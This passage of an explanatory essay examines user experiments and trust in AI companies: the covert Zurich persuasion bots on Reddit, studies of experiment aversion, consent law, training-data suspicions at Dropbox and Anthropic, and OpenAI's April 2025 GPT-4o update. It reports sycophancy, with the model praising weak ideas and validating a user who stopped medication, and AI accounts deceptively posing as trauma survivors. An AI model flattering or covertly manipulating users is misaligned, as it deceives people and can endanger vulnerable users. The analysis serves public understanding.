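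The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. An ethics commission there had already investigated and formally warned the lead researcher. It replied that it had no power to block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate anyway because the project yielded important insights and the risks were "minimal". Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit, which had also learned of the experiment only afterwards, banned the accounts and announced legal demands, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported.

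*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) seems to weaken the claim that consent would have ruined the study. Before this experiment began, its participants agreed to take part and learned that they might encounter persuasive information, though the persuasion itself remained covert. The researchers also had a system that immediately alerted them to sensitive or unsafe exchanges. This design is an imperfect substitute for the Zurich one, because people who know that persuasion is possible may be more on guard than people on an ordinary forum. But the moderators of r/changemyview had worked with researchers before and told Retraction Watch that they were glad to help those who asked first.

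A member who suspected bots on the forum was right, but would have been wrong to blame Reddit for them. The discovery also gave people a reason to suspect everyone else. In the comments under Retraction Watch's report, a member of a small Reddit group about a video game had no doubt that the others in it were human. Another reader advised checking them, since Reddit was "basically 95% bots at this point". The reader gave no evidence for the figure, and finding 33 bot accounts on a forum of 3.8 million people does not support it.

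### Why people object to experiments

Both experiments made people angry, and researchers disagree about why. People may dislike experiments as such, or they may dislike what particular experiments do to people, in which case they would dislike it at least as much if a company did it to everyone.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found evidence for the first in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read one version of a short story about somebody making a decision, then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In one story, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Depending on the version, he prints the precautions on the doctors' badges, puts them on posters, or randomly assigns patients to one or the other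 to find out which works better. In the first study, the badge averaged 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

The gap was smaller in most other settings. It averaged a *d* of 0.44 across six other subjects, including self-driving cars and genetic testing, and was almost zero for basic income. When an employer tested two ways of enrolling staff in retirement plans, a minority of participants (37%) objected to the experiment, compared with 19% for either way alone.

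In the four studies where researchers classified participants' explanations for their ratings, 18% of those who had read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or informed the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy for everyone made this complaint, although none of the stories mentioned consent. Another 24% of those who had read about an experiment objected to experimenting on people at all, with phrases such as "guinea pigs". Some thought that the expert in the story should already have known the answer. Education and scientific knowledge made almost no difference, and health workers disapproved about as strongly as laypeople.

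*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2018) used six studies to test whether people find experiments by companies such as Amazon acceptable. It found that people judge an experiment to be about as acceptable as its worst policy. When they accepted every policy in an experiment, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. When they found one policy unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself.

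The two teams' results conflict partly because they compared different things. Meyer and colleagues compared the average rating of an experiment with the average rating of each policy. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, pointed out that this can produce an apparent dislike of experiments where none exists. Suppose that half of people rate policy A at 5 and policy B at 3, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 4. If everyone judges the experiment by the half they like less, it gets a 3 from everybody and comes out a full point below both policies. More generally, if person *i* gives the policies ratings *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*, the average of people's lower ratings can never exceed the lower of the two averages:

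$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(a_i,b_i)\;\le\;\min(\bar a,\bar b)$$

A fair test should therefore compare the experiment with each person's own least favourite policy. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate this comparison. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies, measured how strongly the two ratings correlated, and used that correlation to pair ratings from the original data. Across seven scenarios, the average rating was then 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the least favourite policies, so the data no longer showed an aversion to experiments.

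They left out the hospital checklist and a story about blood-pressure drugs. Some aversion remained in both, but they thought the wording caused it. In the checklist story, for instance, only the director who runs the experiment visibly withholds one of two potentially life-saving reminders. Meyer's team did not accept that its analysis had a problem, and described the new analysis as combining old data with new to reach a different conclusion.

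In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues then had each of 1,955 participants rate both policies and the experiment, which was the comparison their critics had asked for.

| Scenario | Average rating of each person's least favourite policy | Average rating of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 |
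| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 |

In four of the five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less. The worst-condition theory can't explain why 24% of participants called the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither policy. But 37% ranked the experiment best of the three options, so opinions of experiments are more divided than the averages suggest.

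Later replications kept the dispute going. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023), Mažar and two researchers at Aarhus University reported seven studies of medical experiments, with participants from several Western countries. An exact repeat of one of Meyer's studies produced the same aversion, but according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, six versions with changed wording and questions did not. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the team had changed many things at once, so nobody could tell which mattered, and that some of its measures had shown aversion.

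Meyer and Heck's group later surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, by Vogt, Heck and colleagues, reports that between 28% and 57% of participants, depending on the scenario, rated the experiment below both of the policies it compared, while between 6% and 35% rated it above both. Aversion was lowest for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody could assume that experts already knew what worked.

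A good number of Americans in online surveys do show the aversion, but its size depends heavily on the subject and the wording. Most of the evidence comes from one research group and from brief stories about medicine. The anger over Facebook and Reddit does little to show which theory is right, since both predict it. A machine that poses as a rape survivor would offend people even if every user met it, and many would also object if Facebook permanently hid their friends' good news. A chatbot company's test of two polite ways to end an answer is closer to the cases on which the two teams disagree.

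### Which experiments need review and consent

The main US rules on research with people are in a federal policy called the Common Rule. It requires ethics review, and usually informed consent, for research that the federal government funds or conducts. Many universities apply similar standards to their other research. Trials of new drugs and medical devices need review regardless of who funds them. A company that tests its website with its own money is normally outside these rules, which is why Verma wrote that Facebook had no obligation to follow them.

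The purpose of a test also affects whether it counts as research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a company testing which of two buttons its customers prefer has a narrower aim. Hospitals use the same distinction. Meyer and colleagues note that comparing badges with posters often counts as "quality improvement", which needs neither review nor consent.

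Even research that a university board reviews may proceed without consent. Boards usually waive consent for low-risk trials that would not be feasible otherwise, according to Vogt and colleagues. They can also declare a study exempt from most requirements if it falls into a low-risk category. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, researchers used Meta's own A/B testing tool to test vaccination adverts in six countries without asking anyone for consent. Their board agreed to this because Meta gave the researchers only totals.

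| Experiment | Ethics review | What people heard beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook feeds, 2012 | Cornell's board treated it as Facebook's internal research | The general terms of use |
| Vaccination adverts on Meta | The University of Texas at Austin declared it exempt | No request for consent |
| AI accounts on Reddit, 2024–25 | The University of Zurich approved it | Nothing |
| Eight-week persuasion study, 2026 | Yale and Columbia declared it exempt | That they might meet persuasive information |

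The outcome of an ethics review is a poor guide to whether participants were asked for consent. Nobody in the Zurich study was asked, even though the study had approval. The Yale–Columbia study was exempt, but all of its participants were asked for consent.

The DETOUR Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have required online services to notify users and get their consent before any "behavioral or psychological experiment or research", including A/B tests, according to *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024). Congress did not pass it.

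EU law requires ethics review for trials of medicines, but not for every experiment on people. For social research, the requirement comes from national law, universities and funders. Companies that test products must instead comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one basis, but a company can often rely on another, such as its legitimate interest in improving a service, provided that users' rights do not outweigh it. The company must still tell users in general terms what it does with their data. The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as ethnicity and political opinions, which the Zurich system tried to guess, although Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own data protection law.

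Jaidka and Ahmed note that the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions. The ban applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely, so it would not cover a routine comparison of two chatbot styles.

### The case for A/B tests

Meyer and colleagues defend A/B tests regardless of how many people dislike them. A company has to give its users some version of a product, and whichever one it chooses will affect them. If it gives everybody version A on a hunch, nobody consents, and nobody finds out whether B would have been better. Meyer and colleagues describe ordinary life as often just "the A condition of an A/B test that was never conducted". If half of users get B instead, each of them is in the same position as if everybody had been switched to B. Someone who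 would accept either version has no obvious reason to feel wronged because other people got the other one.

Testing can also protect users. Suppose a company with 10 million users is choosing between two versions of a chatbot, and one of them, unknown to anyone, leads one user in a thousand to follow harmful advice. If the company releases that version to everyone, 10,000 people are harmed. If it first tests it on 100,000, about 100 are harmed, and the company has a chance to notice the problem and stop.

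Intuition is poor at predicting the effects of changes, even ones that sound kind. The education company Pearson drew public criticism for testing encouraging messages in its teaching software at some schools and not others. Students who didn't receive the messages attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might well have added the messages for everybody. Similarly, before the Facebook study, some researchers had suggested that friends' happy posts make people feel worse by comparison. If Facebook had acted on this by quietly showing everyone fewer happy posts, few people would have called it an experiment, but judging by Kramer's figures, it would have made users' own posts slightly gloomier.

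Meyer and colleagues warn that decision-makers who expect public anger may impose changes without testing them or run their experiments in secret. Critics objected to Facebook's experiment only after it published the results, and companies that keep their results private avoid such criticism. Heck and colleagues suggest that organisations could reduce objections by explaining that the usual alternative to a test is a guess "based on the highest-paid person's opinion". Asking for consent may help less than expected, since Vogt and colleagues report that many people object to such experiments even when the scenario presented to them specifies consent.

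Meyer and colleagues apply this defence only to experiments where both versions are acceptable and nobody has good reason to think one is worse. A test also protects users only if it measures the harm in question. OpenAI's A/B tests of a GPT-4o update looked favourable, but the company withdrew the update in April 2025.

It also assumes that users would have got A or B anyway. Facebook had to rank posts somehow, so it could make at least some version of the argument. But members of r/changemyview would not have encountered invented trauma counsellors if researchers from the University of Zurich hadn't put them there.

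## The suspicion that companies train on private conversations

People who suspected Facebook or the Zurich researchers of experimenting on them were right. In December 2023, many Dropbox users believed that the company was giving their stored files to OpenAI as training data, and they were probably wrong. Nearly three years later, a biologist wondered whether Anthropic had trained Claude on his unpublished research, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Such worries are widespread. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. On average, the users doubted that their conversations would stay private, although almost half had discussed their health with ChatGPT.

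### The Dropbox switch

Dropbox had added tools that summarised a document or answered questions about it. Users then noticed a switch called "Third-party AI" in their settings, already turned on. Beside the switch, Dropbox explained that it used AI from vetted partners, and promised, "Your data is never used to train their internal models." The partners would delete the data within 30 days.

The setting determined whether Dropbox's AI tools could use another company's model. When a user asked for a summary, Dropbox sent the text to OpenAI, where a model summarized it within its context window, which involves no training. *The ‘A.I.’ Trust Crisis*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, notes that, according to Dropbox, the setting made no difference to people who never used the AI tools.

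Dropbox firmly denied that the files were training anything, but many users did not believe it. Willison (2023), in *The AI trust crisis*, traces part of the problem to the wording. Dropbox wrote in its published principles, "We will not use customer data to train AI models without consent." Willison then found the switch on in his own account, though he had never touched it, and he did not think this meant he had consented. But a user who took the switch for a record of her consent could conclude from the published principle that Dropbox was allowed to train on her files, even though the text beside the switch ruled training out. Dropbox had left the switch off in the European Economic Area and the UK, which is unlikely to have reassured users elsewhere.

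Dropbox was also vouching for OpenAI, which said at the time that it did not train on text sent through its API, the channel other companies' software uses to reach its models. OpenAI did train on ChatGPT conversations, including those of paying customers other than businesses on its Enterprise plan. A Dropbox user who had heard that OpenAI trained on people's chats was right, but she had to know about the API to see why her files were different. She also couldn't check OpenAI's promise, because the company did not publish what was in its training data.

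Users had good reasons to object. The tools sent their documents to another company, OpenAI, which could keep them for up to 30 days, and Dropbox had turned the setting on without asking. The claim that OpenAI also trained on the documents was based on that setting and on distrust of OpenAI.

### The belief that Facebook listens through phones

Willison compares the Dropbox affair to the older belief that Facebook listens to people through their phones' microphones and shows them adverts for whatever they talk about. He rejects that belief because phone operating systems don't let apps use the microphone invisibly, and privacy researchers can inspect what a phone sends to Facebook. He adds that transcribing so much speech would be extremely expensive, and that Facebook has cheaper and very effective ways to target adverts.

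He also argues that Facebook denies it, that a lie would ruin its reputation if exposed, and that too many employees would have to keep the secret. These arguments are weaker than the technical ones, which do not depend on anyone's honesty. Facebook's emotion experiment stayed out of public view for more than two years, until the researchers published it themselves.

Coincidence can explain the adverts that seem to prove the belief. Suppose that a woman sees 5,000 adverts a year, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching something she has just talked about. She should expect about five matches a year. If the matches are independent of one another, the probability of at least one is

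$$1-(1-0.001)^{5000}\approx 0.993.$$

A user who sees thousands of adverts is almost certain to see one that matches a recent conversation, and she will probably remember it and forget the rest. Matches are also likely to be more common than chance would predict, because advertisers know details such as her age and what she has looked at online, and people talk about what they have been looking at. She can test whether the microphone is responsible by turning off the app's permission to use it. If the uncanny adverts keep coming, the microphone isn't needed to explain them.

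Willison has spent years trying to talk people out of this belief, with little success. Someone who has seen such an advert minutes after a conversation trusts that experience more than his arguments. The podcast *Reply All* investigated the belief in 2017 and also concluded that Facebook was not listening and that believers could not be persuaded. Their resistance does not make the belief a delusion, because people who reject a stranger's technical arguments might still accept other evidence, and few believers will have tried the permission test.

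The comparison with AI training is useful but limited. Researchers can detect a phone sending recordings to Facebook, but they can't see what OpenAI does with a document it receives. OpenAI also says that it trains on some of its users' chats, whereas Facebook has never said that it listens to people's conversations. It was therefore more reasonable to doubt OpenAI in 2023 than to believe that Facebook was listening through phone microphones, even if both suspicions were mistaken.

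Willison notes that users have no experience with AI models to go on, only "vibes". He thinks companies could win back some trust by explaining how they train. *The 'A.I.' Trust Crisis* agrees that this would help but doubts that it would be enough, since people also reject very good evidence about the microphone. It calls for privacy law and a way to audit what happens to a file, including whether OpenAI deletes it within the month.

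### A biologist's unpublished research

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents, copies of Claude that work independently, searched a DNA database for 21 hours (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). They picked out a family of enzymes whose genes sit beside a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The row resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART and does not yet know what it does.

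Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had been studying the same enzymes with colleagues for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on his interview with The New York Times, reports that the team called the enzymes "jumbotrons" and had not published its findings. The team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with them. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the enzyme systems on a private Claude account.

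Mestre told CNN that the two groups' results were "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He told Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, that the groups had found the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins (*Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*). He added that extensions had given Claude access to parts of his research environment, including project files on Google Drive and Slack messages.

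He was much more careful about how the overlap arose. He told The New York Times he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". He did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and he told CNN that he could not demonstrate it. He thought it more plausible that people and earlier science had guided the search to a greater extent than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. In the Anadolu interview, he pointed out that Anthropic had asked Claude a fairly narrow question about enzymes called reverse transcriptases and had given it data that experts had already processed. He would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached it without any help from his research.

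Some coverage went further than Mestre did. The Turkish newspaper Sabah ran the same interview under the headline *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), which refers to a "stolen scientific discovery". Sabah wrote that he had implied Claude copied his research, but in the words it quoted, he said he could not tell whether Claude had used his unpublished work.

Anthropic told The New York Times that it was not aware of any earlier published work on ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts. The newspaper's story also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic did not answer CNN's later request for comment.

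The reply addresses both ways Mestre's chats could have mattered, through training or through a biologist at Anthropic who read them. But the quoted wording doesn't specify which Claude models or products it covers, or whether "transcripts" include conversations that users rated or files that Claude opened on Google Drive. If it means that Anthropic trains no version of Claude on users' chats, it contradicts the company's help page, which says that Anthropic uses personal chats to improve Claude when users allow it. Anthropic may have meant only Mythos 5, the model its technical report examines. The statement could then be true, since the company could have trained other models on users' chats but not that one.

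Until August 2025, Anthropic's policy was not to train on personal chats unless users sent feedback or the chats were flagged for safety review. The new terms covered new chats and old ones that users reopened. Mestre said his team had known about the repeats for more than a year, so some of the team's conversations about them may predate the change. Whether later conversations could have been used to train Mythos 5 depends on the team's settings, the kind of accounts it used and when Anthropic assembled the training data, none of which is public.

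*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, contains Anthropic's strongest evidence of an independent discovery. Its records of the search show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the odd repeats, and the researchers traced this behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA in general. A model with that ability could have noticed the repeats without having seen Mestre's notes. The records can't fully exclude an influence from training, though, because a model does not reliably identify or report the sources of its ideas.

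Other biologists knew about these enzymes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Mestre himself says most of the genomic data behind his work came from public databases, so another group could have found the same pattern there. Independent discovery seems the more likely explanation, but Anthropic's denial would be much more convincing if the company specified which models and data it covers.

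The team could use its dated drafts to show that it noticed the repeats first, but not that Claude learned of them from the team. Mestre decided not to wait for an answer and said he would stop using Claude altogether, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

### What companies' terms allow

Mestre's suspicion was plausible partly because training on users' conversations is now normal. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, guided mainly by California's consumer privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. The training data could include uploaded files and sensitive details such as health information. The paper also found that the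 policies often left out essential information about the companies' practices.

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, examined the policies, help pages and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. He too found that all five trained on consumer chats by default. Anthropic says that users choose whether to allow this. Both descriptions fit what happened in 2025, when Anthropic asked existing users to decide and showed them a switch that was already on. Users who clicked "accept" without turning it off allowed training. Dropbox's users had feared a switch like this, but theirs did not control training.

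Opting out does not always cover everything. In ChatGPT, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the opt-out, and Christakis found such a rule at two or more of the services.

A user's choice about training can also affect how long a company keeps their chats. Under the terms Anthropic introduced for Claude in 2025, agreeing to training extends storage from 30 days to five years. Users can cut the longer storage period short by deleting the chat, but deletion can't undo training that has already happened, because the chat's influence is spread across the model's weights.

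All five services reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Google, in Gemini's chat window, warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Depending on the service, a reviewed chat can remain on file for up to three years after the user deletes it, and safety scores may remain for seven.

The five companies also promise not to sell users' data, and Christakis regards these promises as genuine. But the companies share conversations with their contractors, and users usually can't find out who the contractors are or what they can see. A user's belief that people outside OpenAI might read her chats is therefore consistent with OpenAI's stated terms, although a belief that ChatGPT sells them to data brokers is not.

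Neither study checked what companies do with users' data. Christakis says explicitly that he did not audit providers' practices, and terms that allow a company to use data in some way don't prove that it did. As of late 2026, the OpenAI and Anthropic help pages still describe the settings for turning training on or off and the special treatment of rated chats. The February 2026 findings on Gemini may be out of date, since companies often change these terms.

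### The suspicion of hidden advertising

Some users suspected ChatGPT of carrying paid recommendations before OpenAI had announced any advertising. In early December 2025, a paying subscriber posted a screenshot of ChatGPT suggesting they connect the app of the exercise-bike maker Peloton during a conversation unrelated to exercise. Many people took this for an advert, but OpenAI said that it was not testing adverts and that no money was involved. The suggestion came from a feature meant to help people find apps that work inside ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, still accepted that anything that felt like an advert needed care and that OpenAI had fallen short, and the company turned the suggestions off.

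The users were right that ChatGPT was promoting a company's product to someone who hadn't asked about it, but if OpenAI's account is accurate, they were wrong that Peloton had paid. Merchants did already pay OpenAI a fee when people bought something through the checkout it had added to ChatGPT that September, though OpenAI said this did not give their products preference in the results.

Two months later, in February 2026, OpenAI began testing real adverts with logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan, as Christakis describes. Personalisation was on by default, and if users also had memory on, the system could use their past chats and stored memories to choose adverts. OpenAI said it would label the adverts, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT wrote.

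People who predicted in 2025 that ChatGPT would carry adverts were therefore right, but the test does not confirm the separate belief that companies were already paying for mentions in its answers. A chatbot can favour a brand without payment because the brand appears often in its training text, or because a web search returned pages written by the brand's marketers. The user may get a biased recommendation whether or not the brand paid, but OpenAI would have deceived her only if it had taken money for the mention and hidden it.

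Repeating a question in several new chats can show whether ChatGPT keeps recommending the same brand, but not why, since a bias from training and a secret contract could produce the same answers.

### What users can check

Users can look up their settings and the company's promises, but they can rarely find out what happened to a particular conversation.

| Question | What a user can check | What she can't check |
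|---|---|---|
| Can the company train on my chats? | The type of account, the training switch and the published terms | Whether a particular chat went into training |
| Has it deleted a chat? | Whether the chat has gone from her history | Whether copies remain on its servers or with contractors |
| Has anyone read a chat? | Whether the terms allow human review | Who opened it |
| What else can the chatbot open? | Which services she has connected, such as Google Drive | What the company kept from them |
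| Did a company pay for this recommendation? | Whether it has an advertising label | Whether money influenced an unlabelled answer |

A user can try to detect whether a company trains on her chats. She makes up a sentence that contains a random twelve-digit number, types it into several conversations and never writes it anywhere else. When a new model comes out, she gives it the start of the sentence from a different account, with memory and web search turned off, and asks it to continue. A model that had never seen the number would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing it, so a correct answer would be very strong evidence that her conversations had been used in training.

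A wrong answer would be only weak evidence that the conversation wasn't used for training, because models reproduce only a small part of their training text and a company may remove long numbers before training in case they are someone's phone or bank details. Mestre's finding can't serve as a marker in the same way, because the DNA was in public databases where Claude could find the pattern on its own.

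People who can't accept this uncertainty can run a model on their own computer with the internet disconnected. In 2023, Willison noticed that people trusted such models much more with their data. He had just got one running on his laptop, and it seemed to him as good as ChatGPT 3.5. Mestre expects institutions' self-hosted models to become increasingly important for sensitive research.

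## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI says openly that it trains ChatGPT on some of its users' feedback. In April 2025, that feedback helped make GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users, and an ordinary A/B test contributed to that version's release. OpenAI withdrew it within days, but by then some users had concluded that the company builds ChatGPT to flatter people so that they come back. The best evidence on this theory comes from two statements OpenAI published that spring and newspaper interviews with its staff from the end of the year.

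### How the flattering version won

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The engineers wanted a model that was better at science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

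OpenAI kept a handful of versions that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered users who intended to do harm. None measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, so a flattering version could pass this stage as easily as a blunt one.

OpenAI then A/B tested the finalists on some of its users. Staff came to call the winning version HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

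HH still had to pass through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gave HH's good metrics more weight than its testers' judgement.

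OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints started right away. One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law collected more worrying examples. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

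OpenAI had decided by Sunday to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its answers as "more balanced", but GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called "too sycophant-y and annoying" on X. OpenAI did not roll back to an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Users who still found ChatGPT too flattering in May were therefore right, even though OpenAI had announced a fix. In March, before HH came out, Altman had also begun receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

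### What went wrong in training

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer statement on 2 May, it explained that several reward signals rate each of the model's answers during reinforcement learning, based on criteria such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

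A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are only two signals, the main one and the one from thumbs clicks, and that the second has weight *w*:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4*w*. Training pushes the model towards honesty when *w* is below 0.375 and towards flattery when it is above. An engineer who raised *w* from 0.3 to 0.4 would reverse the result without asking for flattery or changing the main signal. OpenAI's statements did not give the real weights.

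OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. The update also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence that it did so in general.

Users' preferences had been part of GPT-4o's training for much longer. The December 2025 Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a method that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Engineers kept using such signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that relying on them too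 much could make the model unsafe. This training may be why GG was flattering too, since OpenAI says it added the thumbs signal in the April update.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs clicks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, and it had already trained HH to earn thumbs-ups. Users who had rewarded flattery during training were likely to reward it again in the test. A good result on a different measure, such as whether the advice was sound, would therefore have been much stronger evidence for HH.

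It is less clear why a version that did well in the test drew so many complaints after release. The most vocal critics may have been a minority whose strong dislike didn't show up in the test's averages. Flattery may also please people at first and annoy them after a week. OpenAI hinted at this when it admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. After the release, people could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT was calling other users geniuses too. OpenAI has not shown that most users disliked HH, and they may never have.

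### What OpenAI disclosed at the time

Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which he compared to a good postmortem, a company's published account of what went wrong in its product and why. In the second statement, OpenAI wrote with unusual frankness that it had released the update despite its testers' doubts because signals from users were positive, and that this "was the wrong call". Newspapers later reported details that made the decision look worse.

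| Subject | What OpenAI had published by 2 May 2025 | What the newspapers added in November and December |
|---|---|---|
| The candidates | How it builds and tests an update in general | Many versions, a handful of finalists, and HH as the winner |
| The A/B test | The users who tried the model seemed to like it | They were also more likely to return daily |
| Doubts among staff | Some testers felt that the model was "slightly off" | Model Behavior objected to its excessive validation and opened a Slack channel about sycophancy |
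| The restored version | Its answers were "more balanced" | It was also flattering, and OpenAI kept it for its technical gains |
| Training on users' preferences | The update added a signal from thumbs clicks | Side-by-side choices had helped to train GPT-4o from the start |

The two accounts of the staff's doubts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. That could be literally true if Model Behavior discussed sycophancy on Slack but left the word out of its test results. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Still, anyone reading the statement in May would have thought nobody had identified what was wrong with HH, and three employees say a whole team had. Outsiders can't settle this without the Slack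 messages.

The statement was also vague about return visits. It disclosed that OpenAI looks at "usage patterns" in A/B tests, but users learned only from the Times investigation, seven months after the release, that daily return had counted in HH's favour. This was the detail most relevant to the suspicion that flattery was good for business.

OpenAI also admitted that it had expected the update to be subtle, so it had not announced it properly and had said too little in its release notes about what had changed. Altman told users on X that ChatGPT's personality was better, but not how it differed. OpenAI promised to explain even small updates in future, including their known limitations.

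### Whether OpenAI built ChatGPT to flatter people

Some users did not accept that the flattery was an accident. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person complained that ChatGPT called people brilliant, visionary and even divine. The user wrote, "That's not refinement. That's manipulation," in response to OpenAI's talk of improving the model's personality.

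This theory is right that OpenAI wants people to come back. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 the company began tracking how often people used the chatbot. Some researchers did not see why this mattered, but by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Staff could see GPT-4o's effect on the number of daily users in internal dashboards. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that training on user signals had produced "a 'wow' bump".

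The pressure to increase engagement continued after the April episode. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", an internal emergency, and told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In early December, Altman asked staff in a memo for "better use of user signals", the type of data that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, took this to mean that OpenAI would boost engagement even if that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The published quotations from the memo don't fully support that reading, and OpenAI says it has adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

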